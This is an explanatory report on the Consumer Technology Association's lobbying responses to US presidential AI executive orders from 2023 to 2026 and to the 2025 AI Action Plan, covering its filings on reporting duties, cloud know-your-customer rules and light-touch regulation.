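# How the Consumer Technology Association has responded to presidential AI executive orders and the AI Action Plan

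## CTA, its AI policy and the presidential actions it answered

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is a US trade association for companies that make or sell consumer electronics or write software for them. It lobbies Congress, the White House and federal agencies on their behalf, develops technical standards, and owns CES, the large technology show held in Las Vegas each January. Since October 2023, two presidents have issued executive orders and plans on artificial intelligence (AI), and CTA has responded in articles, press releases and regulatory filings. It objected to much of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It welcomed President Trump's change of course in January 2025 and praised the AI Action Plan, the 28-page strategy his administration published that July. Under both presidents, CTA asked for what it calls light-touch regulation, with few new government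 rules, heavy reliance on existing law and voluntary industry standards, and federal law in place of state AI laws.

### Members and spokespeople

CTA's president, Kinsey Fabrizio (2025), told a House subcommittee in September 2025, in *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, that CTA had more than 1,200 member companies, 80 percent of them startups or small and mid-sized businesses. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) repeated the total in a statement to Congress the following January. In 2023, Gary Shapiro (2023) had told senators in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* that CTA had over 1,300 members, 80 percent of them "small businesses and startups". The percentage stayed the same even though the category widened to include mid-sized firms, so it is best read as a rough figure.

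It is also a count of companies, so it gives little indication of whose money or priorities influence the association. In a March 2025 filing, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) cited work by Google and Microsoft as examples of what its members do with AI. CTA usually argues against regulation in the name of small firms that cannot afford lawyers, but its largest members had their own reasons to care about Biden's order, which required reports from the developers of the largest AI models.

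CES gives CTA unusual access to officials. The January 2026 show drew more than 148,000 people and 4,100 exhibitors, and Fabrizio interviewed Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), on stage. CTA also writes standards, with accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, and had published eight on AI by November 2023. It therefore has a stake in one of its main requests, which is that policymakers rely on voluntary industry standards. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) put forward two of its own standards when it urged House Judiciary Committee leaders in April 2025 to take that approach in place of "rigid mandates".

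Three people make most of CTA's public statements on AI policy. Shapiro has led the association since 1991 and signed or delivered most of its statements in this period. Michael Petricone was its senior vice president for government and regulatory affairs when he wrote CTA's fullest public reaction to Biden's order. Fabrizio, who joined in 2008, became president and chief executive on 1 May 2026 under a succession plan that the Consumer Technology Association (2026) announced that February. Shapiro remains executive chair and a spokesperson.

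### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. Before the president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget usually gathers comments from the agencies concerned, and the Attorney General and the director of the Federal Register review the draft, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders*. A second Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power that the Constitution grants or Congress has delegated, and that an order that contradicts a statute generally has no legal effect. Biden could demand reports from AI developers only by invoking a power that Congress had delegated in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

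Executive orders are also easy to revoke. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how George W. Bush revoked one of Bill Clinton's orders in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in 2009. A company that builds a compliance department around an order may see that order revoked after the next election.

The limit that matters most to CTA is that a president cannot displace state law by signature alone. This displacement, called preemption, normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under one. CTA's lawyers plainly knew this, because CTA wrote in its March 2025 filing that the AI Action Plan should "ideally" become a statute so that it would override conflicting state laws. This is why so many of CTA's responses to presidential actions end with a request to Congress.

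### The forms a response takes

CTA's quickest response is a press statement. It issued *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026) on 20 March 2026, the day the White House published proposals for federal AI legislation. Opinion articles are longer and have a similar tone. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump gets it right on AI* (2025), Shapiro contrasted Trump's approach with that of the Biden administration, which he wrote "viewed AI development as a problem to be managed".

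CTA sends a witness to congressional hearings or submits a statement for the record, a short text the committee keeps with its papers. These statements can be close to boilerplate. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) called the AI Action Plan "bold, pragmatic, and exactly what America needs" in a statement to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and repeated those words to a House subcommittee four months later.

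CTA's agency filings contain specific requests and occasional complaints that its press releases omit, so they are the better guide to what CTA wanted when the two differ in emphasis. An agency carrying out an order often issues a request for information, a formal call for public comments, and CTA replies with a numbered brief. It filed one with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the tasks Biden's order had given that agency, and two with OSTP in 2025. In its March 2025 filing, CTA first applauds the Trump administration and later asks it to avoid tariffs that "cause inflation and lead to higher prices for consumers". Shapiro's October article, by contrast, does not criticize the administration.

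### The 2023 framework

CTA had a written AI policy before Biden signed his executive order on AI. The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards* (2023) announced a National AI Policy Framework on 13 September 2023 as a contribution to the debate over "appropriate guardrails". Shapiro's Senate statement dates the framework itself to October. The framework proposes federal legislation, and CTA has cited it in filings, letters and testimony ever since.

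Its main idea is that duties should depend on risk. Companies would choose safeguards to suit the particular system they build or use, and lawmakers would avoid writing rules around technical details that soon change. A program that recommends films would need little oversight, while one that helps diagnose cancer would need a lot. John Mitchell, a CTA government affairs manager, put it more bluntly in February 2025, as Casper (2025) reported in *Tech Industry Largely Cheers Trump Hands Off Approach to AI*: "You have to regulate the use cases, not the technology itself."

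The framework also divides responsibility among three roles, which Shapiro named as developers, deployers and implementers of AI systems. A developer builds a system and a deployer puts it into service, as an employer does when it uses a software company's program to screen job applicants. Shapiro did not define an implementer, and CTA's later summaries mostly omit the term. The boundaries between roles are a practical concern for some members. In its March 2025 filing, CTA asked for clear definitions because retailers, for instance, may fall between developer and deployer.

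CTA based the duties on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in January 2023 after consulting industry, including CTA. Under the framework, an organization sets up policies and lines of responsibility ("govern"), works out where and how a system could do harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). CTA's 2024 leaflet *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World* proposes requiring developers and deployers to adopt a governance program with these elements. CTA was therefore asking Congress to make something like the NIST process compulsory, while leaving companies to decide how to carry it out.

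The leaflet goes further for "high-risk" systems, whose developers and deployers would have additional obligations. This position is easy to miss in CTA's later rhetoric, but CTA acted on it at least once. In *CTA Announces Support for the CREATE AI Act* (2024), Shapiro also welcomed the risk-based approach of a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had sponsored it to regulate high-risk uses in fields such as finance and health care. Shapiro asked only that lawmakers treat high-risk systems equally, whatever their size.

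Three other features would soften the obligations considerably:

- **A safe harbor.** This is legal protection for a company that follows a recognized standard. A company could qualify with a certificate from an outside auditor, or by certifying itself.
- **Relief for regulated industries.** The 2023 text, in Shapiro's account, "recognizes" that some companies already answer to sector regulators. By March 2025 CTA wanted the government to exempt such companies from any new AI obligations, and named health care, finance and car manufacturing as examples. Those are also the places where many high-risk uses occur, so an exemption on that scale could leave the high-risk rules with rather little to govern.
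- **Preemption.** The federal law would expressly override "all state and local regulations regarding AI".

This is a bargain in which industry accepts some federal duties in return for escaping state ones. It is less clear how far CTA still supported those federal duties in 2025. Shapiro had told the Senate that the framework contained "generally applicable" governance requirements. In its March 2025 filing, CTA asked that any new rules address specific uses and not apply broadly to AI systems or models, and it praised the NIST guidance because it "is not binding". When Fabrizio restated the 2023 framework to the House that September, she described the required programs as "baseline expectations" for explainability, documentation and testing, and did not mention extra duties for high-risk systems. Her testimony was a summary, so the omission may mean little.

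CTA has also been inconsistent about company size. In its March 2025 filing, it said that new obligations should take account of a firm's size, revenue, age and number of users. Four months later, in *CTA Focused on Advancing Pro-innovation AI Policy* (2025), it described a policy that "applies to organizations of all shapes and sizes", because consumers need to be able to trust all AI systems. CTA may have in mind a law that covers every firm but requires less of small ones, though it has not said so.

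### Shapiro's statement to the Senate forum

On 8 November 2023, nine days after Biden signed Order 14110, Shapiro took part in one of the AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held to inform possible legislation. Shapiro did not mention the order in his five-page written statement, and the Consumer Technology Association (2023) did not mention it in a press release issued the same day. The forum's subject, privacy and liability, partly explains the omission. Reluctance to criticize the administration does not seem to be a reason, because Shapiro attacked the US Trade Representative's decision to withdraw support for digital trade provisions at the World Trade Organization and asked Congress to press for a reversal.

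In most of the statement, Shapiro argued for national rules that would limit companies' legal exposure. He asked for a federal privacy law that would preempt state ones, citing an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that going without one would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. He criticized China for sacrificing personal privacy to the state, and the European Union for the opposite error of burdening companies in the name of personal control over data.

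On liability, he argued that existing product liability law was "well-suited" to AI and that Congress should shield innovators from frivolous lawsuits. In September 2025, Fabrizio still called the law's core principles strong and "uniquely adaptable." But the following month, in a filing to OSTP, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote that liability doctrines "have not kept pace" with AI and needed updating. In both years, CTA wanted legal protection for companies that follow recognized standards.

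### What "light-touch" means

Petricone (2023) gave CTA's direct response to the order, also on 8 November, in *The Good, and the Gaps, in Biden's AI Strategy*. He compared Biden with Bill Clinton, who faced alarm about the internet in the 1990s and, in Petricone's telling, chose a "light-touch" approach with minimal government intervention. Petricone credited that choice with making the United States the world's technology leader. The article mistakenly calls Order 14110 the country's first executive order on AI. Trump had signed one in February 2019, and CTA's own March 2025 filing traces the NIST guidance back to it.

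The policy Petricone had in mind is usually identified with the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the Clinton administration released in July 1997. Rinehart (2024) quotes its explanation that businesses and consumers were wary of online trade because the internet lacked "a predictable legal environment" and because they feared new regulations and taxes. The administration therefore wanted legal certainty as well as restraint. Opponents of heavy AI regulation now cite Ira Magaziner, the Clinton adviser who helped write the framework, and the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* recommends his approach as a model for AI.

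Light-touch policy in the 1990s also involved legislation. Shapiro pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protected online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users posted. The copyright law attached conditions, such as removing infringing material on notice. CTA wants a similar safe harbor for AI, which helps explain why an association that campaigns against regulation keeps asking Congress to pass laws. Its 2026 agenda asks for a ["national, light-touch AI framework"] that is risk-based, technology-neutral and able to preempt "conflicting" state laws, a narrower word than the "all" of 2024.

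Petricone used the early internet as a precedent for AI but offered no evidence that the two are alike in the ways that matter for regulation. The comparison's weakest point is that AI may pose dangers the internet did not, and he dismissed that possibility with a reference to the rogue AI in a *Mission: Impossible* film.

### The presidential actions

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
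- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recalls.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which, as Casper reported, told agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation and called for an action plan within 180 days.
- **23 July 2025:** The administration published the AI Action Plan, in which the law firm Paul Hastings counted more than 90 federal policy actions.
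- **11 December 2025:** Trump ordered the Justice Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House sent Congress a legislative framework that, according to the law firm Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026), discourages new AI regulators but leaves consumer protection laws in place.
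- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, which encourages developers to give the government early access and, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes, disclaims any mandatory licensing.

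## What CTA praised and opposed in Biden's Executive Order 14110

CTA's first reaction to Order 14110 was mild and included no specific objections. CTA's *CEO Statement on AI Executive Order* (2023), issued the day Biden signed the order, described it as "continued progress" toward American leadership on AI, welcomed its provisions on skilled immigration and said that Congress still needed to act. The statement cited CTA research in which 73 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to lead on AI policy and only 29 percent thought the country was doing so.

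Nine days later, Petricone objected to a larger role for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the use of the Defense Production Act, possible new rules in health care and government standards for advanced models. He also accused the administration of caring more about AI's harms than its potential, and called government mandates the greatest danger surrounding the technology.

This was harsher than some other trade groups' responses. The president of TechNet, which represents technology executives, said the order would "strengthen America's AI leadership" and thanked Biden. A US Chamber of Commerce official, quoted in Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*, called it a step toward a risk-based framework, but warned that short deadlines could limit outside comment and that the FTC must stay within the powers Congress gave it. CTA's first statement was close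 to the Chamber's position. Microsoft, a CTA member, called the order "another critical step forward". Large companies have reasons to be polite to a government that buys their services, so such statements may be weak evidence of their private views.

### The provisions Petricone praised

Petricone credited Biden with recognizing AI's benefits, trying to prevent agencies from duplicating each other's work and seeking to attract foreign talent. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) supports all three points. Biden opened by describing AI's "promise and peril", and he created a White House council of 28 named officials, plus a chair, to coordinate the agencies. He gave the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to start speeding up visas for people coming to work on, study or research AI. Homeland Security also had to review immigration routes for AI experts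 and startup founders. Some other immigration provisions only told officials to "consider" a change.

Petricone did not mention the order's direct help for small companies and researchers. Biden told the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and models, which TechNet praised. He also told the Small Business Administration to prioritize up to $2 million in prize money for startup accelerators that offered AI training or technical help. The omission is noticeable in an article about how the order would affect startups, but it may not have been deliberate, since the prize money is small and CTA edited the version on its CES website for length.

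### The FTC, health care and standards

In the order, Biden encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking, to protect competition, consumers and workers. Petricone wrote that the order supported "expanded" regulatory authority for the FTC. He thought it a significant mistake to make the agency the default AI regulator, given its chair's "antipathy toward innovation and American business". But Biden gave the FTC no new authority, and he could not easily have gone further than encouragement, because the FTC is an independent agency and only Congress can enlarge its powers.

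Encouragement from a president can still change what an agency does. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, former FTC chief technologist Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that Biden had nominated the commissioners and that his encouragement "will usually drive results". Chilson also explained how voluntary guidance can gain legal force. After a data breach, the FTC often compares the company's conduct with published best practices to decide whether it acted unfairly. Petricone could reasonably have predicted a more active FTC.

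Petricone's health-care objection fits the order better. Biden told the Department of Health and Human Services to set up a task force and gave it a year to produce a strategic plan, "possibly including regulatory action". The plan was to cover research, drug and device safety, and the delivery and financing of care, which closely matches Petricone's list of affected fields. The department also had to develop a policy for assessing AI tools before they reached the market and monitoring them afterward, and a strategy for regulating AI in drug development.

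None of this was yet a rule, and Petricone said only that the order "opens the door" to rules. His concern for smaller companies is reasonable here, since a startup with one diagnostic product cannot spread the cost of testing across many products. But CTA's own 2023 framework would have placed extra duties on high-risk systems, and medicine is an obvious field where such systems are used.

Petricone was least accurate about standards. He contrasted "government standards" for advanced models with voluntary standards written by industry. But Biden had told NIST to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", which is close to what CTA wanted.

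Petricone did not mention a different provision that would have supported his argument better. Biden told Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials had to coordinate work toward making all or part of them mandatory, which could have turned voluntary guidance into binding rules.

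### Who had to report

The order's most direct demand on private companies was in section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act. It covered companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Such a company had to tell the government about:

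- its current and planned training, and how it protected that process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine its outputs, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were.

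Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order's threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in about eleven and a half days, though it would take longer in practice because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

In September 2024, Commerce estimated in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. Commerce had reason to keep its estimates low because it was defending its own rule, but companies of this size could manage even several times that burden.

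Petricone made CTA's usual argument that excessive regulation falls mainly on startups, which is a weak objection to the reporting duty. The best support for it is the separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden set that threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, and a specialized biotechnology company might reach it. Commerce also expected the number of covered companies to grow as the technology advanced, although it could raise the thresholds in response.

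Petricone also repeated technology policy analyst Adam Thierer's warning of a "regulatory cage" in which innovators need permission. Section 4.2 required companies to report information, but it did not make them wait for approval or give Commerce the power to block a release. Petricone's other complaint was that leading companies had already agreed to safety protocols voluntarily. That is a fair reason to ask what a mandate would add, though those agreements did not bind companies that had not joined them.

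### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Petricone noted that the Defense Production Act dated from the Korean War but, unlike others, did not argue that Biden's use of it was unlawful. The Act lets a president move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue, pay to expand production needed for national defense, and collect information from companies. Biden cited the Act without saying which provision he was using.

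Chilson made three arguments against Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. He said Congress wrote the Act to spur defense production, but Biden was using it to supervise an industry on an "ongoing" basis. He also argued that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills. Finally, he said the Act is an emergency power, and the United States was ahead in AI and faced no emergency.

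In *Executive Orders on AI*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) offered a more careful version of this argument. She accepted that section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information he considers "necessary or appropriate", could plausibly authorize the reporting duty. But the information must help him administer the Act, whose purpose is to secure the supply of goods and services for national defense. In her view, Biden was pursuing broader aims such as fairness and transparency, and AI was not in short supply. She added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a law as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly did so.

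The administration defended its position in the September 2024 proposal. Commerce relied on section 705, which expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The department argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI models and would need more capable ones to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal, disable or misuse them.

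The administration had the stronger argument on the narrow question of collecting information. Chilson's emergency argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's policy statement, quoted by Mehra, which covers defense needs in "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Mehra took several of the aims she criticized from the order's general statements of policy, but the reports required by section 4.2 concerned security and dangerous capabilities, and that section mentioned national defense.

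The critics' stronger point was that Commerce proposed quarterly reports with no end date, which looks more like permanent supervision than an industry study. Mehra was still discussing how courts might rule in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order.

Commerce had already collected some of the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The September proposal would have required companies to report their plans for the following six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce accepted comments until 11 October 2024, but it is unclear whether CTA submitted any. CTA did not dispute the use of the Act in either of its two filings on the order earlier that year.

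### The filing to NIST

The first of those filings, the Consumer Technology Association's *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Request for Information* (2024), is dated 2 February. In it, CTA praised NIST's work and supported a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. CTA wanted the companion to remain voluntary and to address particular uses, because a model that writes shopping lists poses less risk than AI that drives a car.

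Petricone had made light of AI's dangers, but CTA's standards and policy staff gave NIST a long list of them, including false outputs, bias, leaks of confidential data, copyright infringement and prompts crafted to make a model produce harmful material. They also said guidance on testing models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons "would be useful". They still thought the opportunities far outweighed the risks.

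CTA backed NIST's efforts to make model cards more consistent so that people could compare models. In a model card, a developer describes how it built a model, what the model is for and where it falls short. For AI-generated media, CTA supported the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that publishes technical guidelines for certifying where an image, video or recording came from and how it has changed. CTA also accepted that chatbots may need to identify themselves in elections, politics and public services, but opposed a general requirement, arguing that many routine conversations do not need one.

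CTA made its most significant concession on testing, saying there was "consensus" that high-risk systems should undergo appropriate red-team testing before deployment. It said qualified experts independent of the product team should do the testing, but opposed rigid checklists, arguing that testers need to explore and adapt. It asked that reports of the results focus on how models performed, "as contemplated in the EO", rather than include detailed records of every input and output. Three months after Petricone had attacked the reporting duty, CTA was citing part of the order's approach as a sensible limit.

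CTA was much more guarded about audits. It said they were "not per se undesirable" and could help reduce harmful bias, but warned that inflexible audits would be costly, particularly if companies had to publish the results or give them to the government, and that competitors might exploit the information. It preferred to let companies assess themselves and keep the answers private. That would protect trade secrets but leave customers and regulators relying on a company's account of its own product. Model cards only partly address this problem, because the developer writes those too.

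CTA's use of "voluntary" seems somewhat inconsistent. In the same filing, CTA noted that its 2023 framework called for all AI developers to adopt NIST's guidance, then asked NIST to avoid even an "implicit" mandate. One possible explanation is that CTA would accept a requirement as part of the deal it had offered Congress, but not from NIST, which could give it nothing in return.

### The filing on the know-your-customer rule

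CTA opposed the government more firmly in its second filing, which addressed a rule Commerce proposed in January 2024. The rule would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who rented computing power, under Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021. Under Order 14110, providers would also have to report when a foreign customer used that power to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Biden based this reporting requirement on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act did not apply.

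In its filing of 29 April, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) said it shared the government's commitment to security but argued that the rule was far too broad. Some of its points had little to do with AI. It wanted Commerce to exclude blockchain networks, which have no central operator to check identities, and services that only deliver web pages or look up internet addresses. CTA rightly called it inconsistent for Commerce to define the covered products as ones on which customers can run software of their choice, yet say that the definition covered these delivery and lookup services.

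CTA's main argument on AI training was that cloud providers generally cannot see what their customers are building. A provider knows how much computing power a customer rents, but not what the resulting model can do, how the customer trained it or what safeguards it has. Customers would be unlikely to volunteer such valuable secrets for a report to the US government. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires providers to judge a model's risk, but a weaker one to the minimum Biden had specified, which was the customer's identity and the existence of a training run above the threshold.

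CTA also argued that computing power was only a rough guide to a model's size and capabilities, and "not a strong indicator of risk". A small model trained for a harmful purpose could fall below the threshold while a large harmless one exceeded it. But CTA conceded that "[b]etter benchmarks do not yet exist" and that computing capacity and the type of infrastructure were the only criteria a provider could observe. Its supporting evidence was also weak, because it cited an online glossary entry about computing speed, whereas the order's threshold for models counted total operations.

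CTA also argued that Commerce's rule might conflict with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Under the act, the government needs a subpoena to obtain basic subscriber details from a provider, a court order for transaction records and a warrant for the content of communications. Commerce had not explained which of these it would use to obtain data on training runs. CTA added that requiring providers to log customers' internet addresses might amount to a form of surveillance that the law forbids without a court order. It asked Commerce to explain how the rule would work alongside the act.

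CTA also warned that customers might move to foreign cloud providers, which would weaken American companies and leave the government with less visibility than before. Other governments might also demand similar information from American companies operating abroad. Both outcomes are plausible, but CTA didn't estimate how many customers would leave. That number would depend heavily on whether foreign providers could offer enough computing power for models of this size.

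CTA asked Commerce to split the proposal by narrowing the identity checks and moving AI training into a new proceeding, with more input from industry and other experts. It pointed out that government advisers and companies had already studied the identity checks, while the training reports were new, and that NIST and its foreign counterparts were only beginning to agree on how to evaluate models. A separate proceeding might well have produced a better rule, but it would also have delayed any reporting by months at least, which would not have hurt the companies that objected to reporting.

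It is unclear what became of the proposal. When Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require the AI training reports. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order of his, which he left in place.

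## The revocation of Biden's order and what CTA sought from the AI Action Plan

President Trump dismantled Order 14110 in two steps, first revoking it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded numerous other Biden orders, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The revocation ended Biden's instruction that developers share safety-test results with the government, a provision described in Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). It did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the order in the previous 15 months.

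Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed three advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance", and to grant exemptions where they could not do so immediately. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan. Trump gave them a goal but almost no instructions about the plan's contents, which left plenty of room for lobbying.

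CTA does not seem to have issued a statement on the revocation, although it commented on other decisions that week. On 22 January, Shapiro welcomed Trump's delay of tariff increases (Consumer Technology Association, *CTA CEO*, 2025). Two days later, he said Trump's new orders "reflect what we've said for years", namely that America must lead on AI and digital financial technologies (Consumer Technology Association, *America Must Lead on AI, Digital Financial Technologies*, 2025). He then asked Congress for a national AI law based on CTA's 2023 framework, and did not mention Biden's order. CTA had greeted Biden's order in much the same way, so its first-day statements are a poor guide to what it thought of either president's orders.

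### Letters to the new administration

CTA became blunter over the next few weeks. In a letter to the *New York Times* on 12 February, Shapiro described a "Sputnik moment" and called on the country to "unshackle American innovation". A week later, he and Fabrizio wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, calling the order for an action plan a "critical reset" and summing up CTA's program as "less red tape, more risk-taking" (Consumer Technology Association, 2025).

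AI was one of ten subjects in the letter. Shapiro and Fabrizio also wanted easier mergers, so that startups could find buyers, and federal rules allowing fully self-driving cars without steering wheels or brake pedals. They asked the administration to support the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for internet-connected devices. They were less complimentary about trade, writing that tariffs should be "a tool, not a tax on American businesses and consumers".

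CTA also signed a letter to Trump, dated 12 March, with 13 other organizations, including TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce. The National Foreign Trade Council, or NFTC (2025), published the letter. The signatories wanted the plan to keep foreign markets open to American AI. They asked Trump to resist rules like the European Union's, protect cross-border data flows and stop governments from forcing companies to disclose source code. They also urged the United States to stay in international bodies and press its case at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere.

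### The verdict on Order 14110

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) made its most detailed requests in its filing of 14 March. It wrote that Order 14110 "reflected a misguided approach to AI policymaking" that favored complex and costly regulation "at the risk of slowing innovation and growth". Two sentences later, it referred to past mandates that "slowed innovation and growth", but it offered no evidence that they had done so.

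CTA's one example was also wrong. It criticized the Biden administration for using the Defense Production Act to impose know-your-customer rules on cloud providers. But Biden based those rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) and the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) show. CTA seems to have confused them with the reporting duty for AI developers, which appears in the same section of the order.

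CTA's April 2024 complaint about the burden on cloud providers does not depend on which law Biden used, but the mistake about the law made the rules look like more of a legal stretch than they were. The identity checks came from Trump's own 2021 order, so CTA was presenting an earlier Trump policy to his administration as an example of Biden's overreach.

### What CTA asked for

CTA asked the administration to rely on industry standards and self-regulation where possible, and to consider new rules only when "absolutely necessary" and after a "vigorous cost-benefit analysis". It preferred rules for specific uses, arguing that a general rule would burden thousands of applications that posed no risk. CTA also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

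In a new field, a cost-benefit test will tend to weigh against new regulation, because compliance costs are usually easier to estimate than harms that have not happened yet. CTA pointed to a precedent from 2020, when the first Trump administration told agencies not to hold AI systems to an impossibly high standard.

CTA also asked the administration to oppose foreign requirements, starting with Europe's, that companies test models before deployment. A year earlier, it had backed such testing for high-risk systems in its filing to NIST. The two positions are compatible if CTA objected only to legal mandates, or only to testing general-purpose models, but it did not explain the difference.

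In several areas CTA wanted the government to do more:

- **Transmission lines.** CTA wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to have greater authority to choose routes for interstate power lines and approve them, so that data centers could get electricity sooner. CTA addressed this request to the administration, but only Congress can enlarge the commission's powers.
- **Self-driving vehicles.** It asked two federal safety agencies to write rules asserting their exclusive authority to test, approve and oversee automated driving. For a carmaker, one federal approval may well be worth more than an absence of federal rules.
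- **Open data.** It wanted the government to build large datasets on which American businesses could train AI. This would help smaller firms that cannot assemble their own.
- **Export controls.** It supported continued limits on adversaries' access to critical technology, in coordination with allies, and more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them.
- **ENERGY STAR.** It asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep running this voluntary label for efficient products, arguing that it reduced demand on the grid without regulation. Shapiro had written to the agency's head about the program three days earlier.

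These requests fit CTA's light-touch agenda better than they may appear to, because ENERGY STAR is voluntary and the vehicle and transmission proposals would replace or override state decisions. Still, they show that CTA objected only to particular kinds of government action, mainly those that impose duties on its members.

CTA wanted to keep only part of Biden's policy on data centers. Six days before leaving office, Biden had signed the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) on AI infrastructure, which directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three federal sites each that companies could lease for advanced AI data centers. Companies would pay for the infrastructure, and new clean electricity would have to match the data centers' demand. CTA called the leasing sections an "unworkable national industrial policy" and asked Trump to remove them. It wanted to keep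 the sections that simplified procedures and those that gave private companies incentives, which are also a form of industrial policy.

### How the requests fared

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three parts. The first is about innovation and includes repealing federal rules that hinder AI, encouraging models that anyone can download and modify, and retraining workers. The second is about building data centers, chip factories and power supplies. In the third, the White House proposes selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips from adversaries. The plan consists mostly of recommendations to federal agencies, so agencies might not act on a request even if the plan includes it.

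Some of the White House's proposals were not light-touch. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the White House wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias". It also wanted federally funded research institutions to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their customers, with enforcement rather than "voluntary attestation". CTA's public reactions to the plan mentioned neither proposal.

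Apart from those on state AI laws, copyright, standards and frontier models, CTA's main requests fared as follows:

| CTA's request in March 2025 | What the White House put in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis before any new AI rule | A search for existing rules to revise or repeal, but no test for new ones | Absent |
| Rules for specific uses of AI | Standards for fields such as health care and energy, but no general limit on broad rules | Partly adopted |
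| Regulatory sandboxes | Sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence", with regulators' support | Adopted |
| Opposition to foreign AI restrictions, starting with Europe's | Advocacy against "burdensome regulations" in international bodies, without naming the EU's AI law | Partly adopted |
| A federal center of technical expertise on AI | A large role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST | Adopted |
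| Support for data centers and domestic chipmaking | Faster permits, and fewer conditions on chip subsidies | Adopted |
| An end to leasing federal land for AI infrastructure | Federal land for data centers and their power plants | Absent; the White House chose the opposite |
| More federal authority over transmission lines | Upgrades to existing lines and changes to power markets | Absent |
| Federal action against state policies that single out data centers | Nothing specific | Absent |
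| Continuation of ENERGY STAR | No mention | Absent |
| Large public datasets for training AI | Scientific datasets and secure access to restricted federal data | Partly adopted |
| Federal rules for self-driving vehicles | A passing reference to self-driving cars under manufacturing | Absent |
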